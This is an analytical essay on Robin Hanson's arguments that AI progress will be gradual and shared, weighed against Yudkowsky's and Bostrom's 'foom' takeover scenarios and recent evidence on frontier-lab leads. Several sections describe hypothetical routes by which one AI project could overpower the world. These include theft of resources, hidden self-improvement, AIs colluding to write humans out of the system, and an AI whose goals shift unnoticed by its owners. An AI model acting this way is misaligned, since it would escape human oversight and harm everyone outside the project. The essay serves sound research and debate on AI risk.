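# Robin Hanson's arguments that AI progress will be gradual and widely shared

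## The dispute over a sudden, local jump in AI power

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University. Since 2008 he has argued, mostly on the blog Overcoming Bias, that artificial intelligence will progress gradually and that many firms and countries will share the gains. He mainly disputes a scenario nicknamed "foom", or local intelligence explosion, in which one initially small AI project becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined within hours to months. Its best-known defender is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, who used to write on the same blog.

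Hanson worked in AI before he was an economist. In *This Time Isn't Different*, he recalls reading two articles around 1983, one by the AI researcher Doug Lenat, and quitting a physics doctorate in Chicago for Silicon Valley. He writes in *AI Progress Estimate* that he researched AI from 1985 to 1993, first at Lockheed and then at NASA Ames.

The debate with Yudkowsky began in earnest in November 2008. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools improve one another so fast that it plans to keep them to itself until it can suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. Several weeks of posts followed, including guest contributions from Carl Shulman and James Miller. In June 2011 the two met for a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street, on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would control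 a much larger share of the world than the first farmers and industrialists did. The audience favoured Yudkowsky 45 to 40 beforehand and Hanson 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson remarked in *Debating Yudkowsky* that this probably showed little, since contrarians usually win such debates. MIRI published the posts and a transcript as a free e-book, Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which is 730 pages long according to Häggström (2013). When the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Hanson responded with a post called *I Still Don't Get Foom*, and in August 2017 he explained in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* why the question matters so much.

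### How one project would take over

Hanson's 2017 post describes the steps most clearly, although he thinks the whole sequence unlikely. It starts with a single AI system and a small supporting team, whose combined resources and abilities are tiny on a global scale. The team finds and applies a big innovation in the system's design, which greatly improves performance. The team and system can then quickly find several related innovations, which improve performance further. Other AI teams, and everyone else, improve much less over the same period.

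Once the project has built in all its innovations, its system is better than the rest of the world combined at at least one key task. That task might be theft, where the system takes resources from others while stopping them from taking its own, or innovation, where it keeps getting better at a wide range of mental tasks with the same resources. Either advantage lets it accumulate resources until it is in effect more powerful than the world economy. The whole process takes hours to months. Hanson also allows for a version without a string of discoveries, in which the system crosses some natural threshold or reaches a scale at which extra size brings disproportionately large gains in ability.

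The demanding part of foom is that the small project has to beat everyone else, including other AI teams with machines of their own. A machine much smarter than any person isn't enough, and neither is a world full of such machines that grows faster than today's world.

Whether AI power could jump suddenly in one place depends partly on how AI systems are built, a subject on which Hanson uses some terms in his own way. He defines intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. Brains and programs do those tasks by combining modules, parts that each do one kind of mental work. A system's content is the knowledge, detail and specialised parts it has accumulated, and its architecture is its overall design. In the 2008 debate he defined architecture as a system's most important and least modular features. By 2017 he was using "architectural" much more broadly, for any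 discrete change with big consequences. Under the later definition, a new training method or a lucky piece of engineering would count if it mattered enough, so the question about architecture becomes one about the size of advances in general.

Lumpiness is the degree to which the value of innovation comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. Early in the Hanson and Yudkowsky volume, Hanson lists fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor in a race will outdo the others. One of them, "lumpy design", widens the gap. Leaks of information and shared technical standards narrow it because they let rivals copy. Yudkowsky agrees with these factors and proposes several more, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He focuses mostly on recursivity and on the way early wins help a competitor win again.

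### The case for expecting it

At Jane Street, Yudkowsky described "a brain in a box in a basement". In his scenario, a programming team much like existing ones gets some deep new insights, combines them with what others have published, and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself.

Yudkowsky's argument for a sudden jump is about feedback. Natural selection improved brains for millions of years, but brains hardly changed how natural selection works. People have since improved their technology enormously with brains whose basic structure has stayed the same. In both cases, the process making the improvements was more or less fixed, whereas an AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking would improve that process too. Yudkowsky compares this to a bond. If an investor spends the interest, total returns after time *t* grow in a straight line, *y = mt*. If the investor reinvests it, returns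 grow in proportion to what is already there, *dy/dt = my*, which gives the exponential *y = e^(mt)*. Human technology already grows roughly exponentially. If that growth feeds back into itself, Yudkowsky expects it either to peter out, because each improvement yields too little further improvement, or to accelerate abruptly ("go foom"). He thinks diminishing returns are unlikely to be exactly strong enough to produce smooth growth in between.

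Besides self-improvement, he points to hardware and human evolution. An AI that is improving slowly might take over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rent more computing power, and the same methods might then produce self-sustaining improvement, much as a pile of uranium goes critical when someone adds more uranium. Computer chips also run billions of serial steps per second, while neurons manage about a hundred, so a program that thought well might think very fast. And humans pulled far ahead of chimpanzees with broadly similar brain anatomy, which he takes as a slight hint that general intelligence has a threshold.

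Hanson was not persuaded by the growth mathematics. He replied that in real economies dozens of factors speed one another up, yet the total usually still grows at an ordinary exponential rate; a modeller who picks two of them and leaves out diminishing returns can get explosive growth on paper. The bond comparison has another gap, because the equation describes how fast *y* grows but not who owns it. If every AI team has a self-improving system, all of their systems may improve rapidly together.

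Part of Yudkowsky's answer is that a well-designed mind would have little need of the outside economy. He thinks such a mind needs so little data that a small group of programmer-teachers, and later a large store of electronic text, would be enough. He also thinks intelligence is mostly architecture, and that architecture is mostly deep insights, which one team can have and another lack.

Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in *Superintelligence*. In Hanson's summary of the book, a project's system first passes the level of an ordinary adult with ordinary tools. It then passes a "crossover", after which it does most of the work of improving itself, and finally the combined intellectual capability of present-day humanity. Bostrom calls this takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if months or years, and slow if decades or centuries, and he considers fast or moderate more likely.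 Unless projects collaborate extensively beforehand, he expects the leading one to gain a decisive advantage and become a "singleton", a single power over everyone, because its rivals would probably be too far behind to catch up in time. Hanson praised the book's thoughtful analysis of foom's consequences and possible policy responses, but complained that Bostrom assumed foom more than he argued for it.

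Hanson's wording makes the opposing view seem slightly easier to attack than it is. He describes Bostrom's premise as a project that takes over the world within a few weeks, but a moderate takeoff can last years. Yudkowsky likewise said that his argument would hold just as well if the foom lasted two years instead of a week. Hanson reasonably replied that if the AI became visible after the first year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping such a project secret for two years would be difficult but hardly unheard of. The length of the takeoff therefore matters, mainly because it determines how long everyone else has to notice, copy or intervene. But by December 2008 Hanson had already said that he thought the main disagreement was about locality, meaning whether the growth happens inside one project or across a whole industry.

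### What Hanson concedes

Hanson has always found it plausible that machines will outperform people at more and more kinds of mental tasks, and eventually at nearly all of them. After the Jane Street debate, he wrote, "Future superintelligences will exist." The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2013), agreed with Hanson that a superintelligence would come gradually and from many places if it came at all, but was surprised that Hanson so readily accepted that it would come.

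He also expects growth to become extremely fast. In 2008 he thought the past record gave reason to watch for a transition sometime in the next century, lasting several years, to a world growth rate 100 or 1,000 times higher. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, so a hundredfold speedup would mean a doubling roughly every eight weeks, and a thousandfold speedup one every five or six days. A later recap of his position, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, allows more time for the transition to arrive ("the next few centuries") but still describes it as taking about a decade, after which the economy may double every few months or faster.

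"Gradual" here means that no single project suddenly leaves the rest behind. Change after human-level AI could still be faster than anything in history, so Hanson is not predicting a slow and comfortable century.

Hanson's view that growth can be both very fast and widely shared comes from his reading of economic history. In *Foom Debate, Again*, he counts three times when the growth rate of the world's overall capacity jumped and stayed up: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The gains spread more equally with each jump. Humans displaced their rivals. At Jane Street, he estimated that about half of farming's spread came from farmers taking territory and half from locals copying and interbreeding with them. Industry began in Britain, which never came close to owning the world economy. Hanson attributes the trend to innovations leaking more easily over time.

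Yudkowsky calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis", because each side can keep offering the comparison it prefers. Hanson describes the three cases as a useful but weak guide. They are weaker still because the only one that both men accept as a precedent, the arrival of humans, was also the most lopsided.

Hanson doesn't rule out foom, but he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely it is. At the start of their Jane Street debate, Hanson said there was a chance Yudkowsky was right, that somebody should be working on it, and that Yudkowsky looked like a good candidate.

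Hanson can also see how one kind of AI might plausibly bring a sudden gain. A brain emulation, or "em", is software that copies the working of a particular human brain. An almost-working em isn't very useful, so years of effort might yield little until a project had a copy that could hold a conversation and do a job. A large part of human ability would then move into machines at once, and nobody would have had to invent it because it was already in the scanned brain. For this reason, Hanson set ems aside in 2014 and limited his objection to ordinary software.

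A sudden gain need not lead to a takeover. In Hanson's 2008 account of an em race, the first successful project is probably no more than about a year ahead, its ems are expensive at first, and most of the later savings come from many small improvements that rivals can also make. The leader earns trillions, and its home country might at most dominate the world as Britain once did. Shulman thought this far too mild. He argued that the first project could scan a few loyal experts and run millions of copies with exactly the same aims, forming a cartel more cohesive than any in history, and that a government that understood the stakes would nationalise the project. Hanson answered that commercial projects would choose people for their earning power and sanity, which seldom go with pathological loyalty, and that even twins fight. Shulman's point seems stronger where a state runs the project, and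 Hanson more or less conceded this when he said that an em project under an economically powerful Stalin would not be a pretty sight.

### Why it matters whether foom is likely

Hanson presses the point because he thinks that, without foom, society already has the tools it needs. The 2017 post compares AI systems to organisations such as firms, cities and nations, which are more powerful and smarter than individual people but remain largely under control. Outsiders keep firms in check without understanding their inner workings or approving their actions in advance. Hanson lists law, competition, social norms and politics as the means of doing this. The victims of a rogue firm can take it to court or stop dealing with it, bystanders can shun it, and political coalitions can shut it out. Whoever builds an AI also has good reason to keep control of it, as a founder does with a company. The rest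 of the world could mostly wait and deal with problems as they appear.

Foom would break this arrangement, because nobody outside the project would be strong enough to enforce anything. Safety would then depend on the system's initial design. Hanson therefore thinks that a low probability of foom makes work on AI risk now much less valuable to society. He maintained this view in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), saying that people will know more about the problem later and that money and effort spent today have other uses.

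Hanson recognises another motive for such work: the present generation wants to keep control over all future ones, biological or artificial. Every generation so far has lost that control to its successors, and he thinks preventing this would be very hard and not obviously worth doing.

In 2008, Yudkowsky challenged the step from "no foom" to "the usual institutions will cope." He said it is much easier to argue that AIs won't race ahead of each other than that AIs as a group won't race ahead of humans. A population of AIs with no concern for people could agree among themselves to write people out of the system. Hanson replied that the AIs would rely on property rights and similar institutions to keep the peace with one another, and could not easily strip humans of their share without endangering those institutions. He may be right, but this is a claim about how institutions work when abilities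 differ enormously, and it could be wrong even if he is entirely right about foom.

Hanson's case against foom raises three questions, and answering one does not settle the others. The first is whether a single project could innovate faster than everyone else combined, which it would have to do to outgrow them. The second is whether AI advances through a few big insights, which one team might find and keep, or through many small ones that no team could produce alone. The third is whether human-level AI is as far away as Hanson once inferred from experts' estimates of how far their fields had come in twenty years. He concluded that it would probably take at least a century, and maybe many centuries.

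## Whether one project could outgrow the rest of the world

In 2014, Hanson's main objection to Bostrom was to ask what would let one small project innovate so much faster than the rest of the world, which is already innovating as best it can.

Hanson's view of intelligence makes it hard for one project to outgrow the rest of the world. A system that performs well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, and a system that innovates well across that range needs better versions of all of them. Hanson thought building such a system was far beyond a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons or rockets. He imagined someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and involves iron and coal, and so pictures a blacksmith forging an industry alone and threatening the town with it. Real industry took thousands of inventions and was spread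 across thousands of places.

### How fast it would have to grow

Let *s* be the project's share of the world's total capability, by whatever measure. The ratio of the project's capability to everyone else's is then *s/(1 − s)*. If the project's capability grows at rate *g* and the rest of the world's at rate *w*, this ratio grows at rate *g − w*. If the two rates are equal, the project's share stays the same, however fast both grow.

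Suppose a project starts with a millionth of world capability and reaches half of it in four weeks. Its capability relative to the rest of the world's has to grow a millionfold, which takes about 20 doublings, or one every 1.4 days. That is about 3,900 times faster than a world economy that doubles every 15 years. Even if the takeover lasts two years, the project has to double about every five weeks, 150 times faster than the economy.

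The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a similar estimate using budgets, in a guest contribution to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's book. He calculated that a team with a billion dollars would need a roughly 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the world, which he called conceivable but unlikely. One reader objected that a project might not need to do that much, since it might only have to overpower some armies, or steal faster than the world economy grows. Christiano replied that theft works only for someone who is better at it than the rest of the world, and that an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its own assets confiscated. The reader was right that a takeover doesn't require half of everything, but a project with a smaller target still has to beat whoever is defending it.

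### Feedback and secrecy

Yudkowsky answers the 2014 question by pointing to feedback from self-improvement. Hanson replied that if this feedback works nearly as strongly outside the project as inside, it raises *w* along with *g* and gives the project little advantage. Grace similarly noted that in Bostrom's account, most of a system's improvement comes from the outside world until the "crossover", which suggests that the outside world is improving about as fast until then.

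A project could try to keep the feedback to itself by hiding its advances so that others can't build on them, but it would give up income. Innovators usually sell access to what they make and use the proceeds to fund their next round of work. Grace gave the example of a lone inventor of writing, who might reasonably have seen it as a way to speed up all further invention but would still have been unwise to hoard it in a solitary grab for power.

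Daniel Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) argues that a project can take the lead without innovating faster than the rest of the world. In his toy model, each project either publishes its innovations or keeps them private, and every project can use whatever others have published. The project that has kept the most innovations private then has access to more innovations in total than any rival, even though its rivals together produce far more.

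The model is sound but limited, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the world makes 100 innovations a year, of which the leader makes and hides ten while everyone else publishes. After three years the leader can use 300 and the others 270. That 11% advantage is not enough to conquer the others unless the thirty hidden innovations are unusually valuable or greatly speed up the leader's own work. The leader also needs its rivals to keep publishing after it has stopped.

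Kokotajlo thought a leading project could keep quiet for about five years with funding from investors, a parent company or a government. He pointed out that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was then losing about a billion dollars a year. Costs are now much higher. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Leading AI companies*, a running list of findings from the research group Epoch AI. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reported that the finance chief of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had privately questioned whether the company could pay for future computing contracts if revenue did not grow faster. Firms in this position can hold back a model for a while, but they can hardly stop selling. A government could afford to stop sales if it took over a project, and Kokotajlo's scenario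 allows for such a takeover.

### Many services or one agent

A single project might also outgrow the rest of the world if AI naturally took the form of one all-purpose agent. Hanson considered this possibility in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), which discusses a book-length report by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. Drexler proposed that advanced AI will consist of many narrow services, such as translation, planning or testing other systems, often supplied by separate firms. Learning a task and performing it would be separate services. AI would still be used to improve AI, but no system would have to improve itself, and a service with a narrow task would have little reason to take over the world.

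Hanson quotes critics who expect unified agents to win anyway. Peter McCluskey suggested that a single agent might cure cancer hours or months sooner than a system that needs people to split the task into smaller goals and check each one. He found it unsettling to think how strong the temptation to use such an agent could be. Rohin Shah argued from the history of deep learning, in which systems trained end to end had repeatedly beaten systems with a structure imposed by engineers. Another critic added that many complex tasks don't divide neatly, and that services needing the same faculties would be more efficient if combined.

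Hanson treats this as an old question about firms, which economists call "make versus buy". A firm gets bigger when it makes something itself instead of buying it. This tends to make sense when the work needs tight coordination with the firm's main decisions, or when a useful contract with an outsider is hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms are usually more efficient. Marx and Engels expected a monopolist to take over each industry and those monopolists to then merge, but most scholars today think firms would not become so huge even without regulation. Hanson suspected that AI researchers were making the same mistake about software. He wrote that even the best machine-learning systems of 2019 had a lot of internal structure, and that systems of much larger scope would need more.

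Shah's prediction has been more accurate so far. The models at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines results from many tests, are general-purpose systems. But half a dozen companies make them, and most rent them out to any paying customer. So Hanson could be wrong about how many tasks one system will handle and still be right that no single owner will control the best systems.

### An estimate below one percent

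In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay for Quillette, Hanson expected many organisations to supply AIs of similar ability, and progress to be rapid but seldom lumpy. He put the probability of a foom that ends in disaster at "much less than one percent".

Hanson argues that one project's AI could outgrow the rest of the world in this way only if several conditions held together. The AI has to find a way to improve itself far faster than any earlier method allowed. That method has to work across a very wide range of tasks and through many orders of magnitude of improvement, and it has to stay secret within the project. The AI also has to change from a tool into an agent with its own goals. Those goals have to change radically as it grows, and its owners have to miss the change even though they test and monitor a very profitable system. Hanson considers most of these conditions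 unlikely individually, and the combination much less likely.

How much rarer the combination is depends on whether the conditions are independent. If six independent conditions each have a probability of one in four, all six occur together about once in 4,000 cases. If the initial breakthrough has a probability of one in four but makes each of the other five conditions 70% likely, the combined probability is about 4%. That is more than 150 times higher, even though the individual steps look rare in both cases.

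Several of the conditions do seem connected. A method that greatly improves an AI's ability to improve itself would probably help with many tasks, because improving an AI involves many tasks. A faster method also needs to be kept secret for less time. A much more capable system may also be better at hiding a change from its owners. But a broadly useful method is worth more on the market, which makes hoarding it more expensive.

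Some conditions also apply only to the particular disaster Hanson had in mind. An AI whose goals were wrong from the start would not need to change them. A company or government could use an obedient AI to overpower everyone else, even if the AI's goals never changed and its owners were paying attention. His figure is best taken as an estimate for one detailed scenario. The chance that some project outgrows the world, in any way and for anyone's benefit, has to be higher.

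### Bostrom's argument from leads

Bostrom replies that a project could pull far ahead without a secret method. As Grace summarises his argument, leading projects in past technological races were typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A fast takeoff would turn a lead of that length into an enormous gap, and the runner-up may have begun its own takeoff and still be far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence.

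If capability doubles every *d* months, a project that is *L* months ahead of its rival is *2^(L/d)* times as capable. A six-month lead makes a project four times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every three months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

That factor stays constant if both projects keep growing at the same steady exponential rate, but it increases if growth accelerates. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) uses the curve *Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)*, on which the growth rate rises in proportion to output. If the leader starts at 2 and the follower at 1, with the same constant *k*, the follower has only reached about 1.8 by the time the leader reaches 20, and a twofold gap has become elevenfold. This is a problem for Hanson's argument about feedback, because feedback can favour whoever is further along even when it is equally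 available to everyone.

Trade and copying make it harder for a leader to outgrow the rest of the world. The curve assumes that each party grows on its own output alone, but parties that trade grow together. Forethought points out that the United States, which produces about a quarter of world output, could not outgrow a trading bloc made up of the other three quarters. Followers can also copy what the leader had to discover. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model trained to reason at length, its chart of performance against computing time alone made similar systems much easier to build. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

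One reply to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong argued that copying would soon get harder. Once AIs did the research, hardly any humans would know the secrets, so there would be almost no one to leak them or to recruit as a spy, and a head start of months might be enough. This seems right about spies but is less convincing about products, because customers can learn a good deal from a system just by using it.

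*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues that Bostrom's arguments for a fast takeoff already assume that the takeoff is fast. The argument from leads has this weakness. There is historical evidence about the length of a lead, *L*, but the doubling time, *d*, is a forecast. If capability doubles only every two years, a six-month lead makes a project 19% more capable than its nearest rival.

### The leads of 2025 and 2026

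The leading AI companies were very close together in early 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives scores from the Arena leaderboard, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March, Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means that voters would prefer its answer about 53 times in 100. The Chinese company DeepSeek, at 1,424, would beat Anthropic about 39 times in 100. These votes probably understate differences on hard problems, where most voters can't tell which answer is right.

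Lags in time are easier to put into Bostrom's formula. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about three months behind the best closed models in October 2025 and about four months behind in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The second figure may understate the lag a little. It corresponds to a gap of eight points on the index, which would take almost seven months to close at the frontier's pace since September 2024, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

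How much these lags matter depends again on the speed of progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that better hardware, algorithms and fine-tuning together have the same effect as multiplying training compute more than thirtyfold each year, or doubling it about every two and a half months. At that pace, a four-month lag is a threefold difference in effective compute, a seven-month lag is a sevenfold difference, and a 14-month lag is a fiftyfold difference. These are differences in what goes into a model, and nothing in the record suggests that a laboratory with three times its rival's effective compute is three times as powerful, let alone as powerful as everyone else combined.

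This evidence covers only models that outsiders can test, and laboratories have better ones in-house. The clearest look at such a gap came in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests and found the model roughly seven months ahead of trend at exploiting known software flaws, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, was about three months ahead. Mythos Preview completed one simulated attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that ran the simulation, described the model in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's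 cyber capabilities* as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

Its advantage at finding flaws was less clear. Reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations rose far above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and Epoch AI could not tell how much of the rise was due to the model and how much to the money. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from the model.

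Mythos Preview matters here because hacking is close to theft, one of the two abilities that let Hanson's imagined project outgrow the world. It shows that a private lead of several months in such an ability is possible, and that outsiders may not see it coming, since an earlier internal version had been about level with GPT-5.5. But the lead over the nearest rival was only a matter of months, and Anthropic used it to help other organisations repair their software. In August, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported the British institute's estimate that the best open models were four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. By October, Epoch AI had used one of them, the Chinese model GLM-5.3, to turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 each.

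AI's growing part in AI research could make these leads more valuable. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had been doubling roughly every month. That pace can't last, since it would mean a 4,000-fold increase in a year. It also measures how much the researchers use the agents, which may differ greatly from how much more they discover. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that research by AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade, because the total mental work done by AI is growing over 500 times faster than the human total. Hanson's question applies to this forecast too. If rival laboratories and their customers all have such agents, *w* rises too, but *g − w* can grow if one laboratory keeps a much better research agent to itself, even while the public rankings stay close.

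### When the leading projects are giant firms

Hanson's 2014 argument was about a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources. Anthropic's computing bill, at nearly $40 billion a year, is already about one part in 3,000 of world output. If that share is a very rough guide to its share of world capability, between 11 and 12 doublings would remain instead of 20. Epoch AI reports that the bill has also been growing about fourfold a year, far faster than the world economy. But OpenAI's has been tripling, and if both rates held, Anthropic's spending would take about two and a half years to double relative to OpenAI's. Both firms also fund their growth with money from customers and investors, who are part of the economy that a runaway project would have to outgrow.

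AI revenue is more concentrated than technical ability. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, though Chinese models are only months behind. A small technical lead can evidently bring in much more money, which the leader can spend on more computing power. But according to Axios, investors in April 2026 were betting that several laboratories would succeed. One investor with stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic said a single dominant laboratory would be the bigger worry.

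If a giant firm outgrew the rest of the world, it would not be foom in the strict sense, because the project would not have started small. Hanson could therefore be right that a "brain in a box in a basement" will not outgrow the world and still be wrong that the gains will be widely shared. In his 2023 essay, he is reassured that large organisations supply most AIs, since they are liable for the harm their systems do and have competitors. Large firms are easier to monitor than small projects, but they are also better at lobbying.

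According to Forethought, a company trying to outgrow the rest of the world would need a monopoly on frontier AI, which it might get by automating its research first and then buying up most of the world's AI chips. It would also need factories, machines and robots, because mental work alone doesn't produce half of world output. If it acquired $1 trillion of physical capital and had nine months before a rival caught up, that capital would have to double every month to match the roughly $400 trillion held by the rest of the world. Forethought had estimated a doubling time of about a year for the period just after AI matches humans, and at first thought monthly doubling unlikely. In a later note, it called this more plausible if the company's software had by then improved far beyond human level. Overall, it judged that one company could conceivably outgrow the world but probably wouldn't. The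 government would have strong reasons to step in before the nine months were up, since industrial capacity on that scale can also make weapons.

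## Whether AI advances through one big insight or many small ones

A project without a giant firm's money could still get far ahead of the rest of the world if it had an insight worth more than everything its rivals knew. Hanson doubts that such an insight about intelligence exists, because he thinks intelligence depends on so many modules that "there's no one place to improve it". He gives the example of a blacksmith in the year 1000, who couldn't create an industry for the same reason.

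### Modules, content and Cyc

People who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others. Hanson argued in 2014 that modules alone would produce this pattern, in reply to the idea that it might come from a single underlying quality that a clever design could increase. Suppose a brain has 100 modules whose quality varies independently, and each task uses 50 of them. Two tasks will share 25 modules on average, so people's scores on them will have a correlation of about 0.5 even without any general ability. The pattern therefore fits Hanson's view and the opposite view equally well.

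He thinks software is similar. Programmers spend much of their effort on new modules that closely resemble old ones but work in a slightly different setting. To become much better at learning, a project would have to improve at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. In nine years of AI research, he never saw one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another, and getting many details right mattered more. But those years ended in 1993, long before today's neural networks.

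In December 2008, Hanson used the Cyc project to argue that an AI's content matters more than its architecture. Doug Lenat had concluded from Eurisko, his earlier self-improving program, that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. With Cyc, his team therefore began entering common sense by hand, one logical statement at a time, so that the system would eventually know enough to read and learn for itself. Hanson found this reasonable and expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge. Yudkowsky thought Cyc knew almost nothing. He proposed replacing every English name in such a system with a random symbol and seeing what it could still do. He argued that a chess program would play as well as before, while Cyc would keep little beyond some simple mathematics.

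Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the predictions both men made in their debate, scores this prediction clearly in his favour, since modern systems don't use Cyc's 25 million statements. Hanson had already conceded in 2011 that Cyc might hold too little information or have it in the wrong format.

Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* condenses his case into fifteen one-line points, which Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Four of them bear directly on architecture. Hanson argues that high-level architecture had mattered only modestly in 60 years of AI research, and that new proposals for architectures were increasingly rare. He likens brains to cities and economies, where many capable details matter more than the overall plan. He also writes that progress in algorithms seemed to follow from progress in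 hardware.

A reader complained that the works Hanson cites don't support his points nearly as strongly as he states them, and Muehlhauser agreed. For example, the point about hardware rests on a 2013 study by Katja Grace of chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, quote her main conclusion that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware, mostly in small steps that form a fairly smooth curve over the years. That is decent evidence for many small advances, but similar rates of improvement don't show that one kind of improvement caused the other.

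### Human and ape brains

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence that architecture matters is the human brain. Chimpanzees share about 95% of human DNA, yet they can't understand that Paris is the capital of France. The human brain is roughly four times bigger, but Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference in ability to better algorithms. He argues that if a modest change in the brain's design produced such a large gain, a programmer might get a similar gain from a modest change in an AI's design.

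Hanson answers that the change in brains did little by itself. Human brain modules differed just enough from those of other primates for people to copy one another's discoveries reliably, and the rest of the advance came from accumulated culture. In *The Age of Em* he adds that copying plausibly has a threshold, so a small difference in brains could have had an enormous effect.

In a simple model, each generation of a species makes *k* discoveries and passes on a fraction *r* of everything it knows, so the species' stock of knowledge settles at *k/(1 − r)*. A species that passes on 90% ends up with ten generations' worth of discoveries, while one that passes on 99% ends up with a hundred, even if its individuals are no better at discovering things.

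This explains the human lead well, but it also partly supports Yudkowsky, because a small change in design had a huge effect once it crossed a threshold. Hanson considers that a one-time gain. Machines can already copy information perfectly, so they can't cross the same threshold again, though there may be others. Culture also can't be the whole explanation, because children who grow up without a grammatical language will create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. Brains themselves must therefore contribute a good deal.

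### AlphaGo Zero and the size of advances

In October 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero gave Yudkowsky a new example. The program learned the board game Go only by playing against itself, and was superhuman after three days on four of Google's specialised chips. It used no hand-designed features, and had one neural network instead of its predecessor's two. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) pointed out that discarding centuries of human Go knowledge had improved the program's play. One laboratory had done this without buying components from a wider market. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never threatening a professional to being far better than any of them, without the kind of self-improvement he had expected this to require. He admitted that he had lost money betting against progress that fast.

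Hanson replied that computing has long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression. AlphaGo Zero is another such tool, but in his experience people solve most real problems with complicated combinations of tools, and managing that complexity is the hard part. Go also suits a machine unusually well, since the rules are fully known and a program can play itself any number of times. Yudkowsky granted this, but noted that humans had needed centuries to learn the same closed game.

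By March 2018, Hanson was framing the argument in terms of lumpiness. He wrote that one big advance in AI, like one big earthquake, shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how such events are distributed, though two big ones in a row would be stronger evidence.

The comparison with earthquakes is weaker than it looks. Seismologists have records of many earthquakes, whereas AI has had few candidates for a major advance, so each one should count for more. Suppose, for illustration, that an event like AlphaGo Zero is three times as likely if AI progress is lumpy as if it isn't. Two independent events of this kind would multiply the odds in favour of lumpiness by nine, but one would already triple them, so if two would be strong evidence, one is still some evidence.

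Other technologies do occasionally advance suddenly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) lists ten events that each brought more than a century's worth of progress, at earlier rates, on at least one measure. It also lists 53 smaller or less certain cases. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* applies a model of video-game speedrunning records to machine-learning benchmarks, and concludes that large sudden improvements are infrequent but possible.

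### A test with citations

Hanson also proposed a test of this view. Bigger advances should attract more citations, so if machine learning is unusually lumpy, its citations should be unusually concentrated in a few papers.

The test relies on a regularity that Hanson took from a 2018 article in *Science*. It concerns *c/c₀*, a paper's citations divided by the average for its discipline and year. A paper with 50 citations where the average is ten and a paper with five where the average is one both have *c/c₀ = 5*. Most disciplines have nearly the same distribution of *c/c₀*, which is roughly lognormal, meaning that the logarithms of the values form a bell curve. Since the average of *c/c₀* is one in every field, lognormal curves for different fields can differ only in their spread. A lumpier field would have a wider spread, with more papers far above the average and more far below it. Hanson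 expected machine learning to have about the same spread as other fields.

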